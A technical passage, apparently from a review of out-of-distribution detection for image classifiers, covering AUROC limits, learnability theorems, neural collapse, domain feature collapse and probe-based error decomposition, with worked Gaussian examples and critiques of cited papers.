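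Using the score −*x* requires knowing that OOD images lie to the right. A designer who has only ID data might instead use the ID density, which is highest at 0 and falls equally on both sides, so it ranks images the same way as −|*x*|. An OOD image then ranks below an ID image when it lies farther from 0, which happens with probability 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855.

| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
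| Limit from TV alone | at most 0.950 | at least 27% |
| Likelihood ratio, −*x* | 0.921 | 36% |
| ID density, −\|*x*\| | 0.855 | 48% |

The gap between 0.855 and 0.921 comes from not knowing the OOD distribution, and the gap between 0.921 and 1 comes from overlap. The first gap arises because the density score gives low ranks to ID images far to the left, where OOD images almost never occur. At *x* = −1.5, an image is 148 times as likely under the ID distribution as under the OOD distribution. At *x* = 0.5 the ratio is only 2.7, yet the density score ranks that image higher.

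Assuming a particular OOD distribution helps only if the assumption is correct. If the OOD images actually followed N(−2,1), the AUROC of −*x* would fall to 0.079, while that of −|*x*| would stay at 0.855. Using the density therefore gives somewhat worse detection of one kind of OOD data but much better detection of the other.

### Is the ID density an ideal score?

Morteza and Li define the "ideal" detector as one that accepts an image when its ID density is above a threshold. This is the best detector if the OOD density is the same everywhere, because the likelihood ratio is then proportional to the ID density. For other OOD densities, the "ideal" detector can do worse than the best one, as the example shows.

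The density also depends on how the features are measured. Suppose one feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for ID images, so its density is the same at every value. If the network outputs the square of that feature instead, more values fall near 0, so the density is higher there. A density score then ranks images with values near 0 above the others, even though the squared feature contains the same information. The likelihood ratio doesn't change, because squaring multiplies the ID and OOD densities by the same factor at each point.

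Morteza and Li designed a score called GEM to follow the ID density exactly when the classes form bell curves of the same shape and are equally common. It combines the Mahalanobis distances to all the classes,

GEM(*z*) = log Σₖ exp(−MDₖ(*z*)/2),

instead of using only the smallest. They tested it with WideResNets on six OOD datasets. On CIFAR-100, its average FPR@95 was 57.03%, compared with 57.01% for the ordinary Mahalanobis score. On CIFAR-10, GEM had a higher average AUROC than the energy score (0.932 against 0.919) but also accepted more OOD images at the 95% threshold (37.2% against 33.0%). The bell-curve model may have been inaccurate, or the real OOD data may have been far from evenly spread. The averages can't tell these explanations apart, but they show that a score designed to match the ID density doesn't necessarily detect OOD images better.

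With real features, nobody knows the two densities. Fu and colleagues note that TV is difficult to estimate from a limited sample, and that methods which first estimate the densities work poorly when there are many features. Counting exact matches doesn't help, because two finite sets of 2,048-number vectors may share no vector even if they come from the same distribution. Any score's AUROC on fresh data gives a lower bound on how much separation the features allow, so even when it is low, a better score may exist.

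### What "not learnable" means

The likelihood ratio gives the limit when both distributions are known. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask what an algorithm trained only on ID data can guarantee. They call a combination of an ID and an OOD distribution a domain, and consider a set of domains the algorithm might encounter.

OOD detection is learnable for such a set of domains if some algorithm approaches the best detector in a chosen family on every domain as the ID training data grow. The algorithm's expected shortfall from that detector must stay below a limit that shrinks to zero and is the same for all the domains. Learnability doesn't require perfect detection, because the best detector in the family may itself make errors. If OOD detection is not learnable, no algorithm meets this standard for the whole set, but an algorithm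 may still do well on individual domains.

Fang and colleagues measure the shortfall both by AUROC and by risk, the average penalty for errors. Like this report, they count any amount of overlap, however little of the data it affects.

The bell curves illustrate the problem with AUROC. Suppose the set contains two domains, both with ID data from N(0,1). The OOD data come from N(2,1) in the first domain and N(−2,1) in the second. The best AUROC is 0.921 in each, reached with the score −*x* in the first and *x* in the second. But the algorithm sees the same ID data in both domains, so it has no basis for choosing between the two scores.

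No compromise score reaches an AUROC of 0.921 in both domains. The average of a score's AUROCs in the two domains equals its AUROC against an even mixture of the two kinds of OOD data. The likelihood ratio for that mixture decreases symmetrically as *x* moves away from 0, so −|*x*| is the best score for it, with an AUROC of 0.855. Every score therefore has an AUROC of 0.855 or less in at least one of the two domains, and more ID data can't raise this limit. In this case, the density score gives the highest guaranteed AUROC.

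Fang and colleagues generalize this argument. If detection is learnable by AUROC, the best AUROC against a mixture of two kinds of OOD data must equal the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each kind. Overlap can break this requirement, as it does here, so no useful family of scores is learnable across all possible domains.

### The one-class result and the conjecture

The threshold that minimizes risk also depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose ID inputs come from N(0,1), OOD inputs come from N(2,1), and accepting an OOD input is as bad as rejecting an ID one. If half of all inputs are OOD, the best detector rejects everything above *x* = 1 and makes errors on 15.9% of inputs. If only 10% are OOD, the best threshold moves to about 2.1, and the error rate falls to 7.0%. Keeping the threshold at 1 would leave the error rate at 15.9%, while using 2.1 when half of the inputs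 are OOD would raise it to 27.9%. ID training data contain no information about the share of OOD inputs, so an algorithm can't determine the best threshold from them alone.

Fang and colleagues prove that, when the training data has a single class, OOD detection is not learnable by risk if even one domain in the set has overlap and the share of OOD inputs can take any value. This one-class theorem applies to detectors built from fully connected neural networks, including those that use MSP, temperature-scaled softmax or energy.

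Learnability by risk requires the lowest possible total risk to equal the weighted sum of the lowest possible risks on ID and OOD inputs taken separately. With one class, accepting everything gives an ID risk of zero and rejecting everything gives an OOD risk of zero, so the sum is zero. Overlap makes the lowest total risk positive, so the two are not equal. In this setting, the theorem applies even if the algorithm's designer knows the only possible OOD distribution. An algorithm could then always output the score −*x* and have the best possible AUROC, but it still couldn't choose the best threshold for an unknown share of OOD inputs.

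The proof does not work in general when there are several ID classes. If those classes overlap each other, no detector can label every ID image correctly, so the lowest ID risk is above zero. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is learnable in some special cases like this, even when ID and OOD data overlap.

A simple case shows why this is plausible. Suppose some images are equally likely to belong to either of two ID classes, and the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0.5 for rejecting an ID image. Guessing the class of these images then gives an average loss of 0.5, the same as rejecting them. If OOD images overlap with ID images only in this ambiguous group, rejecting the whole group is the best choice whatever the share of OOD inputs. ID and OOD risk no longer conflict, because rejecting the group doesn't raise ID risk. Real overlap may also include images whose class is clear,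 and the conjecture covers only special cases.

### How far do the impossibility results reach?

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when ID and OOD data occupy separate regions. For detectors built from neural networks, they show that detection is learnable across all domains without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of a fixed size meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the result offers no practical guarantee.

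*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines how much of this pessimism comes from the definitions by distinguishing two standards. Uniform learnability requires a single number of training examples, fixed in advance, to be enough for every domain in the set. Non-uniform learnability lets that number depend on the domain, as long as the algorithm eventually stops and its answer is good enough.

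Even the weaker standard can't be met if the only assumption is that ID and OOD data occupy separate regions. Any finite training set is consistent with many domains, and OOD data in one may lie where ID data lie in another. A detector that rejects inputs from every doubtful region will reject too many ID inputs. If half of the inputs are OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below 25% on every such domain. The proof also refutes a conjecture from an earlier paper by Fang and colleagues that limiting the complexity of the detectors would be enough for learnability when a perfect detector exists. It doesn't address the separate conjecture about overlap with several classes.

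Further assumptions change the answer. The table covers cases where the ID and OOD regions never overlap and the algorithm knows any constants, such as the size of the gap.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regions only | No | No |
| A gap of a known size between the regions | Yes | Only with a further limit, such as a known maximum width of the ID region |
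| The ID or OOD density changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes | Only with a further limit, such as a known maximum width of the ID region |
| The ID region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | Only in one dimension | Only in one dimension |
| The ID region is convex and the ID data have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

If every OOD input is known to lie more than a distance *τ* from the ID region, a detector can accept any input within *τ* of a training example without accepting any OOD input. As the number of training examples grows, the accepted region covers nearly all the ID data. This rule resembles the nearest-neighbour score, which Fang and colleagues also show to be reliable for far-OOD data under similar conditions.

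For a post-hoc detector, the gap must exist in the features. In the earlier example with the dropped coordinate, every ID input is at least 2 units from every OOD input, so the method would work on the inputs. It would fail on the features because they have the same distribution for ID and OOD data. Near-OOD data may lack a gap even before feature extraction, and Fang and colleagues describe the feasibility of near-OOD detection as an open question.

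Garov and Chaudhuri also point out that the impossibility results for overlapping data assume the share of OOD inputs is unknown. If the algorithm knows the share, detection is learnable for some sets of domains with overlap, although the best possible error rate remains above zero. In the bell-curve example, a designer who knows the OOD distribution and the 10% share can set the threshold at 2.1 and reach the minimum error of 7.0%. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a detector could estimate the share from a batch of unlabelled test inputs. The usual practice of setting the threshold to accept 95% of ID images doesn't require knowing the share, because it fixes the ID error instead of minimising the total error.

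The other limit is that the theorems describe the worst case. They assume an opponent can choose whichever domain in the set is hardest for the algorithm, but real test data aren't chosen that way. Garov and Chaudhuri think an analysis of average performance might give more positive results, but they don't provide one. They also acknowledge that their assumptions are generally not enough to explain why detectors work on so many benchmarks.

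We can therefore infer little from a negative theorem about how hard a particular case is. The one-class theorem applies to N(0,1) and N(2,1) because they overlap at every value, but the best score still has an AUROC of 0.921. The theorem would also apply if the OOD mean were 6 or 0, but the best AUROC would be about 0.99999 with a mean of 6 and 0.5 with a mean of 0.

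## Why does classifier training make features overlap?

A classifier's training loss falls when the network separates the known classes, so training encourages the network to keep any image property that helps separate them. A property that only separates known classes from unknown ones has no effect on the loss, because the unknown classes never appear in training. If the network drops that property, ID and OOD images that differ only in that property get the same features.

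Li and colleagues produced this effect with a ResNet-18 trained only on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. Fur or legs would be enough to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs have both. When they gave the network images of dogs, the features largely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

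This result covers only one score, and a plot can't show all 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18's features, so the dogs may still differ from the cats in some direction that the score underweights. But the images themselves contain enough information to tell cats from dogs, since networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes usually do so.

### No reason to keep, or a reason to discard?

A penalty on the size of the weights can remove properties from a classifier's features that the classification loss alone would not. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) show this with a linear model in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. Each input is *x* = *y***a** + **s**, where the label *y* is 1 or −1, **a** is the direction that separates the classes, and **s** is variation independent of the label. Training minimises the classification loss plus the penalty. They argue that the best features ignore every direction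 perpendicular to **a**, because weights on those directions add to the penalty without helping to predict the label. An OOD input that differs from ID inputs only in those directions then has features like those of ID inputs.

The argument works when **a** = (1, 0) and **s** = (0, *n*), where *n* is random noise. The second coordinate is useless, so the penalty removes it, and an input shifted by (0, 5) looks normal. But suppose **s** = (*n*, *n*). The input is now (*y* + *n*, *n*), and subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives the label exactly, so training would keep the second coordinate even though it is still independent of the label. Brightness might play this role in photographs, since it doesn't reveal whether an image shows a cat or a truck but may help the network interpret other cues. The argument therefore needs a stronger condition than independence from the label.

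The penalty also matters because it shrinks weights that the training data leave unused. If a coordinate is always 0 in training, its weights never affect the predictions, so without a penalty they would stay at their random initial values, and an OOD input with a value of 5 there would shift the features. Yang and colleagues list other influences that reduce this leftover sensitivity, including training on randomly cropped and recoloured images, which trains the network to ignore differences in style.

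### Neural collapse and effective rank

If training continues long after the network has stopped making errors on the training images, the features tend towards complete neural collapse, which has four properties:

- The features of each class shrink towards their class average.
- The class averages, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally spaced in angle. With *C* classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(*C* − 1).
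- The weight vector of each class points in the same direction as its class average.
- The classifier's prediction becomes the class with the nearest average.

With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart as seen from the centre. With *C* classes, they span *C* − 1 dimensions, so a fully collapsed ResNet-50 with ten classes would use only nine of its 2,048 feature dimensions.

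These properties describe training images and don't determine where the network maps OOD images. Suppose it maps every cat to one point, and dogs are OOD. If it maps the dogs to the same point, no score can separate them from the cats, but if it maps them even slightly away, distance from that point separates them perfectly. Collapse can therefore make detection either impossible or very easy.

The effective rank measures how many directions the features use. If *q*ᵢ is the share of the total variance along the *i*-th principal direction, then

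effective rank = exp(−Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Complete neural collapse with equally common classes gives exactly *C* − 1. But a low effective rank can have other causes, because the formula doesn't distinguish variance between classes from variance within them. An effective rank computed from ID features also doesn't measure how OOD features vary.

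### Does training on one kind of image erase the domain?

Many practical classifiers are trained on one kind of image, or domain, such as satellite photographs or microscope slides of colon tissue. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, argues that such training removes the information that identifies the domain. Its example is a network that labels Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores his color.

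They divide each image *x* into a domain part *d* and a class part *c*, where *c* determines the label *y*. The theorem uses mutual information, written *I*(*a*; *b*), which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Training is assumed to find features *z* that retain everything the image reveals about the label and that minimise

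*I*(*x*; *z*) − *β* *I*(*z*; *y*),

where the constant *β* sets the balance between compressing the image and predicting the label. Yang and colleagues prove that the solution has *I*(*d*; *z*) = 0.

The proof compares all features that retain the label information. The second term is the same for each of them, so the best features contain the least total information. At this minimum, they contain only the label information. Since *d* is independent of *c*, any information about *d* would be unnecessary.

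Ideal compression of this kind removes all information except the label, so every training image of a class has the same features, as in complete neural collapse. Ordinary training doesn't minimise this objective, and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur. For partial compression, they use Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for guessing the domain from features that contain little information about it. Suppose images come equally often from two domains, so there is one bit of uncertainty about an image's domain. If the features contain only 0.1 bits of information about the domain, any method of guessing it from them must be wrong at least 31.6% of the time.

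However, Fano's inequality doesn't imply that *I*(*d*; *z*) is low when detection is poor, since the score may just use the information badly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say their experiments don't show that *I*(*d*; *z*) is zero.

The independence of *d* and *c* is also a strong assumption. In satellite photographs, colour and texture help to separate forests from rivers, so a classifier has to keep them, and they may also separate satellite photographs from X-rays. The theorem covers only domain information that is unrelated to the known classes, so it doesn't imply that an X-ray must look like a familiar satellite photograph.

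Applying the result to a new domain requires a further step, because the theorem describes *I*(*d*; *z*) on the training data. Suppose *c* is −1 or 1, *d* lies between 0 and 1 on all training images, and the network computes

*z* = *c* + 10 · max(0, *d* − 1).

On the training data, *z* always equals *c*, so it contains the label and nothing about *d*, as the theorem requires. An image from another domain with *d* = 5 gets a *z* of 39 or 41, which any distance score would flag. Another network could compute *z* = *c* everywhere, and the score would then miss the same image. Both networks give the same *z* on the training data, so the theorem doesn't determine which one training will produce.

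To test their theory, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on each of 11 single-domain datasets, leaving out about a third of the classes each time. The omitted classes served as in-domain OOD data, and eight other datasets, including handwritten digits (MNIST), Textures and chest X-rays, served as out-of-domain data. This paper and the 2026 one treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID images rejected as OOD.

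On the colon slides, MSP's out-of-domain FPR@95 averaged 53.0%. (The abstract gives 53% for MNIST alone, but the detailed results show 38.2%.) On Tissue, a set of kidney microscope images, it averaged 76.6%. These are poor results, given how different digits and scenery are from medical images. The Mahalanobis score, computed from features of the same networks, had rates of only 12.5% on the colon slides and 3.8% on Tissue, so the features must have retained plenty of information about the domain, and much of the failure came from the output score.

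The Mahalanobis score wasn't always better. With chest X-rays as the OOD data for the colon network, its FPR@95 was 16.7%, compared with 3.3% for MSP. For held-out Tissue classes, the Mahalanobis score's FPR@95 was 91.4%, so new classes of the same kind were much harder to detect than images from other domains. The theory doesn't address this problem, which is closer to the problem with cats and dogs.

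### Does variance shrink to the class subspace?

The 2026 theory replaces the claim that domain information is lost completely with a weaker one, which Yang and colleagues call domain-sensitivity collapse. Training concentrates the features in a class subspace, the few directions that separate the known classes, and shrinks variation in all other directions. Domain information may survive in those other directions, but at a scale too small for the usual scores to detect.

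The total covariance of the ID features is the sum of a part between classes and a part within them. The part between classes covers at most *C* − 1 directions, so when the part within classes shrinks, almost all the variance lies in those directions. Yang and colleagues then bound the effect on the nearest-neighbour score under these conditions:

- The features have little energy outside the class subspace, where energy means squared length. Its average is at most *τ*². They state this for ID images, but the proof also needs a limit for OOD images.
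- Inside the class subspace, ID and OOD features differ by no more than a small amount *ε*.

Their theorem states that the Wasserstein distance between the ID and OOD scores is at most *ε* + 4*τ*². This distance is the average amount one group's scores would have to move to match the other's distribution. A similar result holds for MSP and energy, under the extra condition that the classification layer barely responds to directions outside the class subspace.

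Detection can be perfect even when the Wasserstein distance between ID and OOD scores is small. Suppose the nearest-neighbour distances are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01 for ID images and between 0.02 and 0.03 for OOD images. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.02, but the AUROC is 1 because every OOD image is farther from the training data than every ID image. Multiplying all the nearest-neighbour distances by 1,000 raises the Wasserstein distance to 20 but doesn't change the AUROC.

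The size of the shift matters only relative to the spread of the scores. If the ID distances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same shift of 0.02 would give an AUROC of about 0.52. Collapse reduces both the shift and the spread of ID scores, so we can't tell from the theorem whether collapse makes detection harder. Total variation does limit AUROC. In the example with perfect detection, it equals 1 even though the Wasserstein distance is tiny.

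The bound also needs correcting, because the theorem uses *τ*² where the first step of the published proof supports a limit proportional to *τ*. For example, suppose all ID images of a class, including the stored training images, lie at the class centre, and every OOD image lies 0.1 units away in a direction outside the class subspace. Then *ε* is 0, *τ*² can be 0.01, and the theorem limits the Wasserstein distance to 0.04. But the nearest-neighbour distances are 0 for ID images and 0.1 for OOD images, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. The *τ*² version holds for squared distances. Yang and colleagues present their bounds as diagnostic tools and don't claim they are tight.

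The argument extends to a version of Mahalanobis distance that adds a constant *λ* to the variances for numerical stability. The directions outside the class subspace then contribute an amount of order *τ*²/*λ*, which is small only if *λ* is much larger than *τ*². With *τ*² = 0.0001 and *λ* = 0.00001, the ratio is 10, so tiny deviations can still have a large effect on the score.

Their averages over eight single-domain datasets fit this explanation. With a ResNet-50, the out-of-domain FPR@95 was 52.7% for energy, 35.0% for KNN and 25.6% for Mahalanobis. The Mahalanobis score gives the most weight to directions in which ID features hardly vary.

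### The audit of eight datasets

Yang and colleagues measured the features of a ResNet-50 trained on each of eight datasets. They classify six as severe cases of collapse because the features' effective rank is close to the number of training classes. The other two, Garbage and Rock, show mild collapse and serve as controls.

| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Variance within classes | Training images | Collapse |
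|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon (tissue slides) | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 46,650 | severe |
| Fashion (clothing) | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% | 31,500 | severe |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% | 50,250 | severe |
| Tissue (kidney cells) | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% | 108,060 | severe |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% | 14,625 | severe |
| Yoga (poses) | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% | 2,307 | severe |
| Garbage (waste items) | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% | 2,310 | mild |
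| Rock | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% | 1,245 | mild |

The effective ranks of Colon, Fashion and Food are close to the *C* − 1 expected under complete neural collapse, which is 5, 6 and 66 respectively. Yoga also has a low effective rank, so its features vary in few directions, but nearly two-thirds of their variance lies within classes, which means the classes have not shrunk to points. Yang and colleagues call Yoga an intermediate case but still count it among the six.

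The paper attributes the two mild cases to the variety of images within each class, which forces the network to keep more information, but the amount of training could also explain them. The three datasets with the most variance within classes are also the three smallest. Each network trained for 300 epochs in batches of 256 images, so the Rock network had about 1,500 weight updates and the Tissue network about 127,000. Neural collapse develops late in training, so the networks trained on the smaller datasets may not have reached it. Training on equal-sized samples for the same number of updates would distinguish between the two explanations.

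Severity also poorly predicts how well detectors work. In the group's 2025 results, the Mahalanobis score's out-of-domain FPR@95 for the two mild cases was 44.2% on Rock and 13.9% on Garbage. For the severe cases, it ranged from 3.8% on Tissue to 52.1% on Food.

The result for Food may be due to the difference between training and test images. In the table, only 2% of the variance is within classes, yet the Food network labels only 53% of test images correctly. It could hardly make so many mistakes if the classes were that compact on test images, so the 2% probably describes training images. New ID images would then be much more scattered than the training images that define normal distances, and many would look unfamiliar.

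The audit also compared the energy of ID and OOD features outside the class subspace. Across five choices of held-out classes for each dataset, the OOD average was higher in 38 of 40 cases with ordinary training, including 28 of the 30 severe ones. Yang and colleagues had predicted this, but it is evidence against the idea that training suppresses these directions equally for both groups. ViM's residual is designed to measure this difference in energy. A higher OOD average doesn't guarantee that the distributions are separate, though, and both averages could still be small.

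The clearest evidence that classifier training makes the features worse comes from fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score from a small DINOv2 transformer as released, and again after training it to classify each single-domain dataset.

| DINOv2 features | FPR@95, other domains | FPR@95, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| After classifier training | 22.3% | 68.3% |

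Classifier training made images from other domains much harder to detect. The effective rank also fell during fine-tuning, while FPR@95 tended to rise. For this reason, both of the group's proposed remedies, domain filtering and teacher-guided training, use the original DINOv2 features. However, classifier training improved detection of held-out classes, because features organised around the known classes are more useful for noticing a new class of the same kind. These comparisons use a single score, so they don't show whether training destroyed the domain information or only made it harder to detect with that score.

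### Do compact classes help detection?

Some detectors take advantage of neural collapse. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, proposed one called NCI, before their work on fDBD. Collapse pulls the features of ID images towards the weight vector of their class and away from the overall mean. Liu and Qin expect OOD images, which had no part in training, to be less well aligned and closer to the origin. If *h* is the feature vector, *μ* the mean of the training features and *w* the weight vector of the predicted class, the score is

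‖*w*‖ cos(*w*, *h* − *μ*) + *α*‖*h*‖₁,

where ‖*h*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute feature values. The constant *α* sets the influence of feature size, and Liu and Qin choose it using images of random noise.

The detector works without complete collapse. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on house numbers was already 0.944 by epoch 50, compared with 0.913 for MSP. Liu and Qin acknowledge that the angle works less well when classes are less tightly clustered, as with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and added the second term to compensate.

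Tight clusters don't guarantee good results either. On the eight single-domain datasets, where collapse was mostly severe, Yang and colleagues measured an average out-of-domain FPR@95 of 44.8% for NCI and 25.6% for Mahalanobis. On Fashion the figures were 38.6% and 6.3%. One possible reason is that small deviations outside the class subspace barely change the angle NCI
uses. If an OOD image lies 10 units from the mean along the weight vector and 1 unit outside the subspace, the cosine is 0.995. If ID images normally deviate by 0.1 units in that second direction, the same deviation counts as ten standard deviations in Mahalanobis distance.

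*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses an image's distances to all the class averages. An ID image should be close to one class average and far from the rest, so its distances should vary a lot. For example, squared distances of 1, 9, 9 and 9 have a variance of 12, and squared distances of 6, 8, 9 and 9 have a variance of 1.5. MahaVar adds this variance to the Mahalanobis score, computed from feature vectors scaled to length 1. With ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the average variance for ID images was higher than the median variance for every OOD dataset Kim and Yoon tested.

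Kim and Yoon derive the high variance of ID images from a relaxed version of neural collapse. In this version, all class averages are the same distance *K* apart, and every ID image lies within *ε* of its own class average, where *ε* is less than *K*/2. If *K* is 10 and *ε* is 1, an ID image is at most 1 unit from its own class average and between 9 and 11 units from every other class average.

This assumption is still demanding because it puts every ID image closest to its own class average. A classifier that chose the nearest average would then never make a mistake, but real networks do. Equal spacing can also be impossible, since a thousand classes need at least 999 dimensions and a ViT-B has 768. Kim and Yoon note that the variance separates ID from OOD images less well there. They still report the best average results among the methods they compared on ImageNet, over three networks that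 include a ViT-B. As with NCI, the benefit depends on OOD images landing away from the class averages. A dog with the features of a typical cat would have the same pattern of distances as the cat, with one small and several large.

Yang and colleagues tried to make classes more compact during training with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The Mahalanobis score then had an average out-of-domain FPR@95 of 34.7%, worse than the 16.2% after standard training. But the contrastive network started from random weights, while the standard one started from weights trained on ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

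Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested the effect of compactness more directly by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without center loss, an extra penalty that pulls each image's features towards its class average. The detector combined Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity and entropy through a small network trained on ID images, house numbers and random noise, so it was not purely post-hoc. Center loss raised classification accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered the average AUROC over three OOD datasets from 0.948 to 0.937.

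That comparison used one training run for each version. When Ray repeated the version with center loss five times, its average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The difference of about 0.012 is therefore not much larger than the variation between runs. Ray suggests that very tight clusters distort the covariance matrix or leave less room between classes for OOD images, but didn't test either explanation separately.

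The evidence that center loss harms detection is somewhat stronger for 50 CIFAR-100 classes that the detector had not seen in training and that were chosen to have no close counterpart in CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.908 without center loss and averaged 0.893 (standard deviation 0.004) over the five runs with it. The harm remains plausible but unconfirmed because there was still only one run without center loss.

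## How much of the error comes from the features and how much from the score?

A probe trained to separate in-distribution from OOD features could help show whether fine-tuning removed the domain information from DINOv2's features or only made it harder for the Mahalanobis score to use. Researchers compare the probe's AUROC on held-out features with the AUROCs of detectors fitted without OOD data. If the probe does much better, the features contain a difference that the detectors don't use. If the probe also does badly, the features may differ little between in-distribution and OOD data.

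### Dividing up the error

In an invented example, the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 0.80. The same score reaches 0.90 when computed from only a subset of the feature directions, chosen using OOD images. A linear probe, which ranks images by a weighted sum of their features, reaches 0.95. The total error is 0.20, the difference between the original AUROC and a perfect 1.

| Comparison | AUROC | Gap | What the gap suggests |
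|---|---|---|---|
| All directions, then selected directions | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.10 | Irrelevant directions add noise to the score |
| Selected directions, then probe | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.05 | The distance formula makes poor use of the directions that remain |
| Probe, then perfect ranking | 0.95 to 1 | 0.05 | ID and OOD features overlap, or differ in a way the probe can't use |

Sampling error aside, the features account for at most a quarter of the error here, because a better probe could only reduce their share. The score accounts for the rest, but a better detector might not be able to remove all of it. In the earlier bell-curve example, the gap between the ID density (0.855) and the best score (0.921) came from not knowing which side the OOD data lay on. Such a gap counts as error from the score here, although ID data alone can't show how to close it.

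### The decomposition on ImageNet

Li and colleagues made this comparison for four networks trained on ImageNet-1K (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16) and three OOD datasets (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist). They trained a separate linear probe for each combination.

They selected directions by applying principal component analysis to the ID and OOD features together, which ranks directions by the variance of the combined features. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest Mahalanobis AUROC. Including OOD features changes the ranking because a direction that separates the two groups gains variance. If both groups have a standard deviation of 1 along a direction and their means are 4 apart, an equal mixture has a variance of 5 there instead of 1.

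This procedure can still miss useful directions. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group and means 0.4 apart separates the groups just as well, but its variance in the mixture is only 0.05, so it may not be selected. The results are therefore for one reasonable selection of directions, and a better selection might improve on them.

The selection raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and closed nearly all of the gap to the probe on the two transformers. This suggests that irrelevant directions caused most of the score's share of the error on those models. They also caused much of the error on Textures and iNaturalist. On the harder OOD data, even the probe couldn't clearly separate the two groups.

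The directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of the other two datasets, so the benefit depended on knowing which OOD data to expect and did not come simply from removing noise by using fewer directions.

Scores that estimate the useful directions from ID data alone had mixed results. On ImageNet-OOD, relative Mahalanobis and ViM improved on the plain Mahalanobis score for the ResNets, but performed about the same or worse for the transformers. The Mahalanobis score with selected directions beat both on all four networks.

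Some of the score's error can be reduced without OOD labels. For the ResNet-50, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which gives every direction equal weight. The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at each step even as the fit to the ID features worsened, so choosing the matrix by its fit to ID data would have selected the worst detector in the series. Müller and Hein also found in *Mahalanobis++* that scaling feature vectors to length 1 makes the Mahalanobis score more consistent across networks.

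### Do larger networks remove the overlap?

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on 12 networks, from ResNet-18 up to ViT-G/14, a DINOv2 transformer trained on 142 million images. The probe's error on ImageNet-OOD fell very slowly as the networks grew. It was still above 5% for ViT-G/14, which means an AUROC below 0.95.

Some of the error still came from the score, too. On every network, the best of six scores (Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis, MSP, maximum logit, energy and ViM) did worse than the probe. Choosing directions with OOD data removed much of this difference, as it had on the smaller networks.

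If the probe ranked all other images perfectly, an error of 5% would mean that 10% of the OOD images had features indistinguishable from those of ID images, because ties count half. Some of these images might be hard to tell from ID images in any representation, for instance because they also contain an ImageNet-1K object, so we can't attribute all of the probe's error to the network.

The 12 networks also differ in training data and training method, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Training data alone can have a large effect. Among the 54 networks tested with MSP, the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for some that had trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on images of the classes that were meant to be new.

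### Evidence from networks that predict material properties

In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) applied the same diagnostic to networks that take a crystal structure and predict one number, such as the material's refractive index. These networks have no classes, so scores such as MSP and energy don't apply. "OOD" here means a kind of material that was absent from training.

Rules such as "contains oxygen" or "has a cubic crystal structure" split each dataset into two groups, with the larger used as ID data and the smaller as OOD data. Graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as atoms linked to their neighbours, were then trained on 90% of the ID materials. Five properties, four network designs and 15 rules gave 300 possible settings, of which 264 had enough materials to test.

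None of the 15 detectors did much better than chance. The best one, which scores an input by its highest cosine similarity to any training example, had a mean AUROC of 0.531 and exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of settings. The linear probe's mean AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.543.

Yu and colleagues sort the five prediction tasks using the linear probe's average AUROC and its lead over the average of the 15 detectors:

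- A task has a "method bottleneck" if the probe reaches at least 0.55 and leads by at least 0.05. The features contain a usable difference, but the detectors miss much of it.
- A task has an "encoder bottleneck" if the probe stays below 0.55. The encoder is the feature extractor, and its features give the probe almost nothing to work with.
- A task is "mixed" if the probe reaches 0.55 but leads by less than 0.05.

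| Property | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Average detector | Cosine | Label using average | Label using cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.601 | 0.522 | 0.569 | method | mixed |
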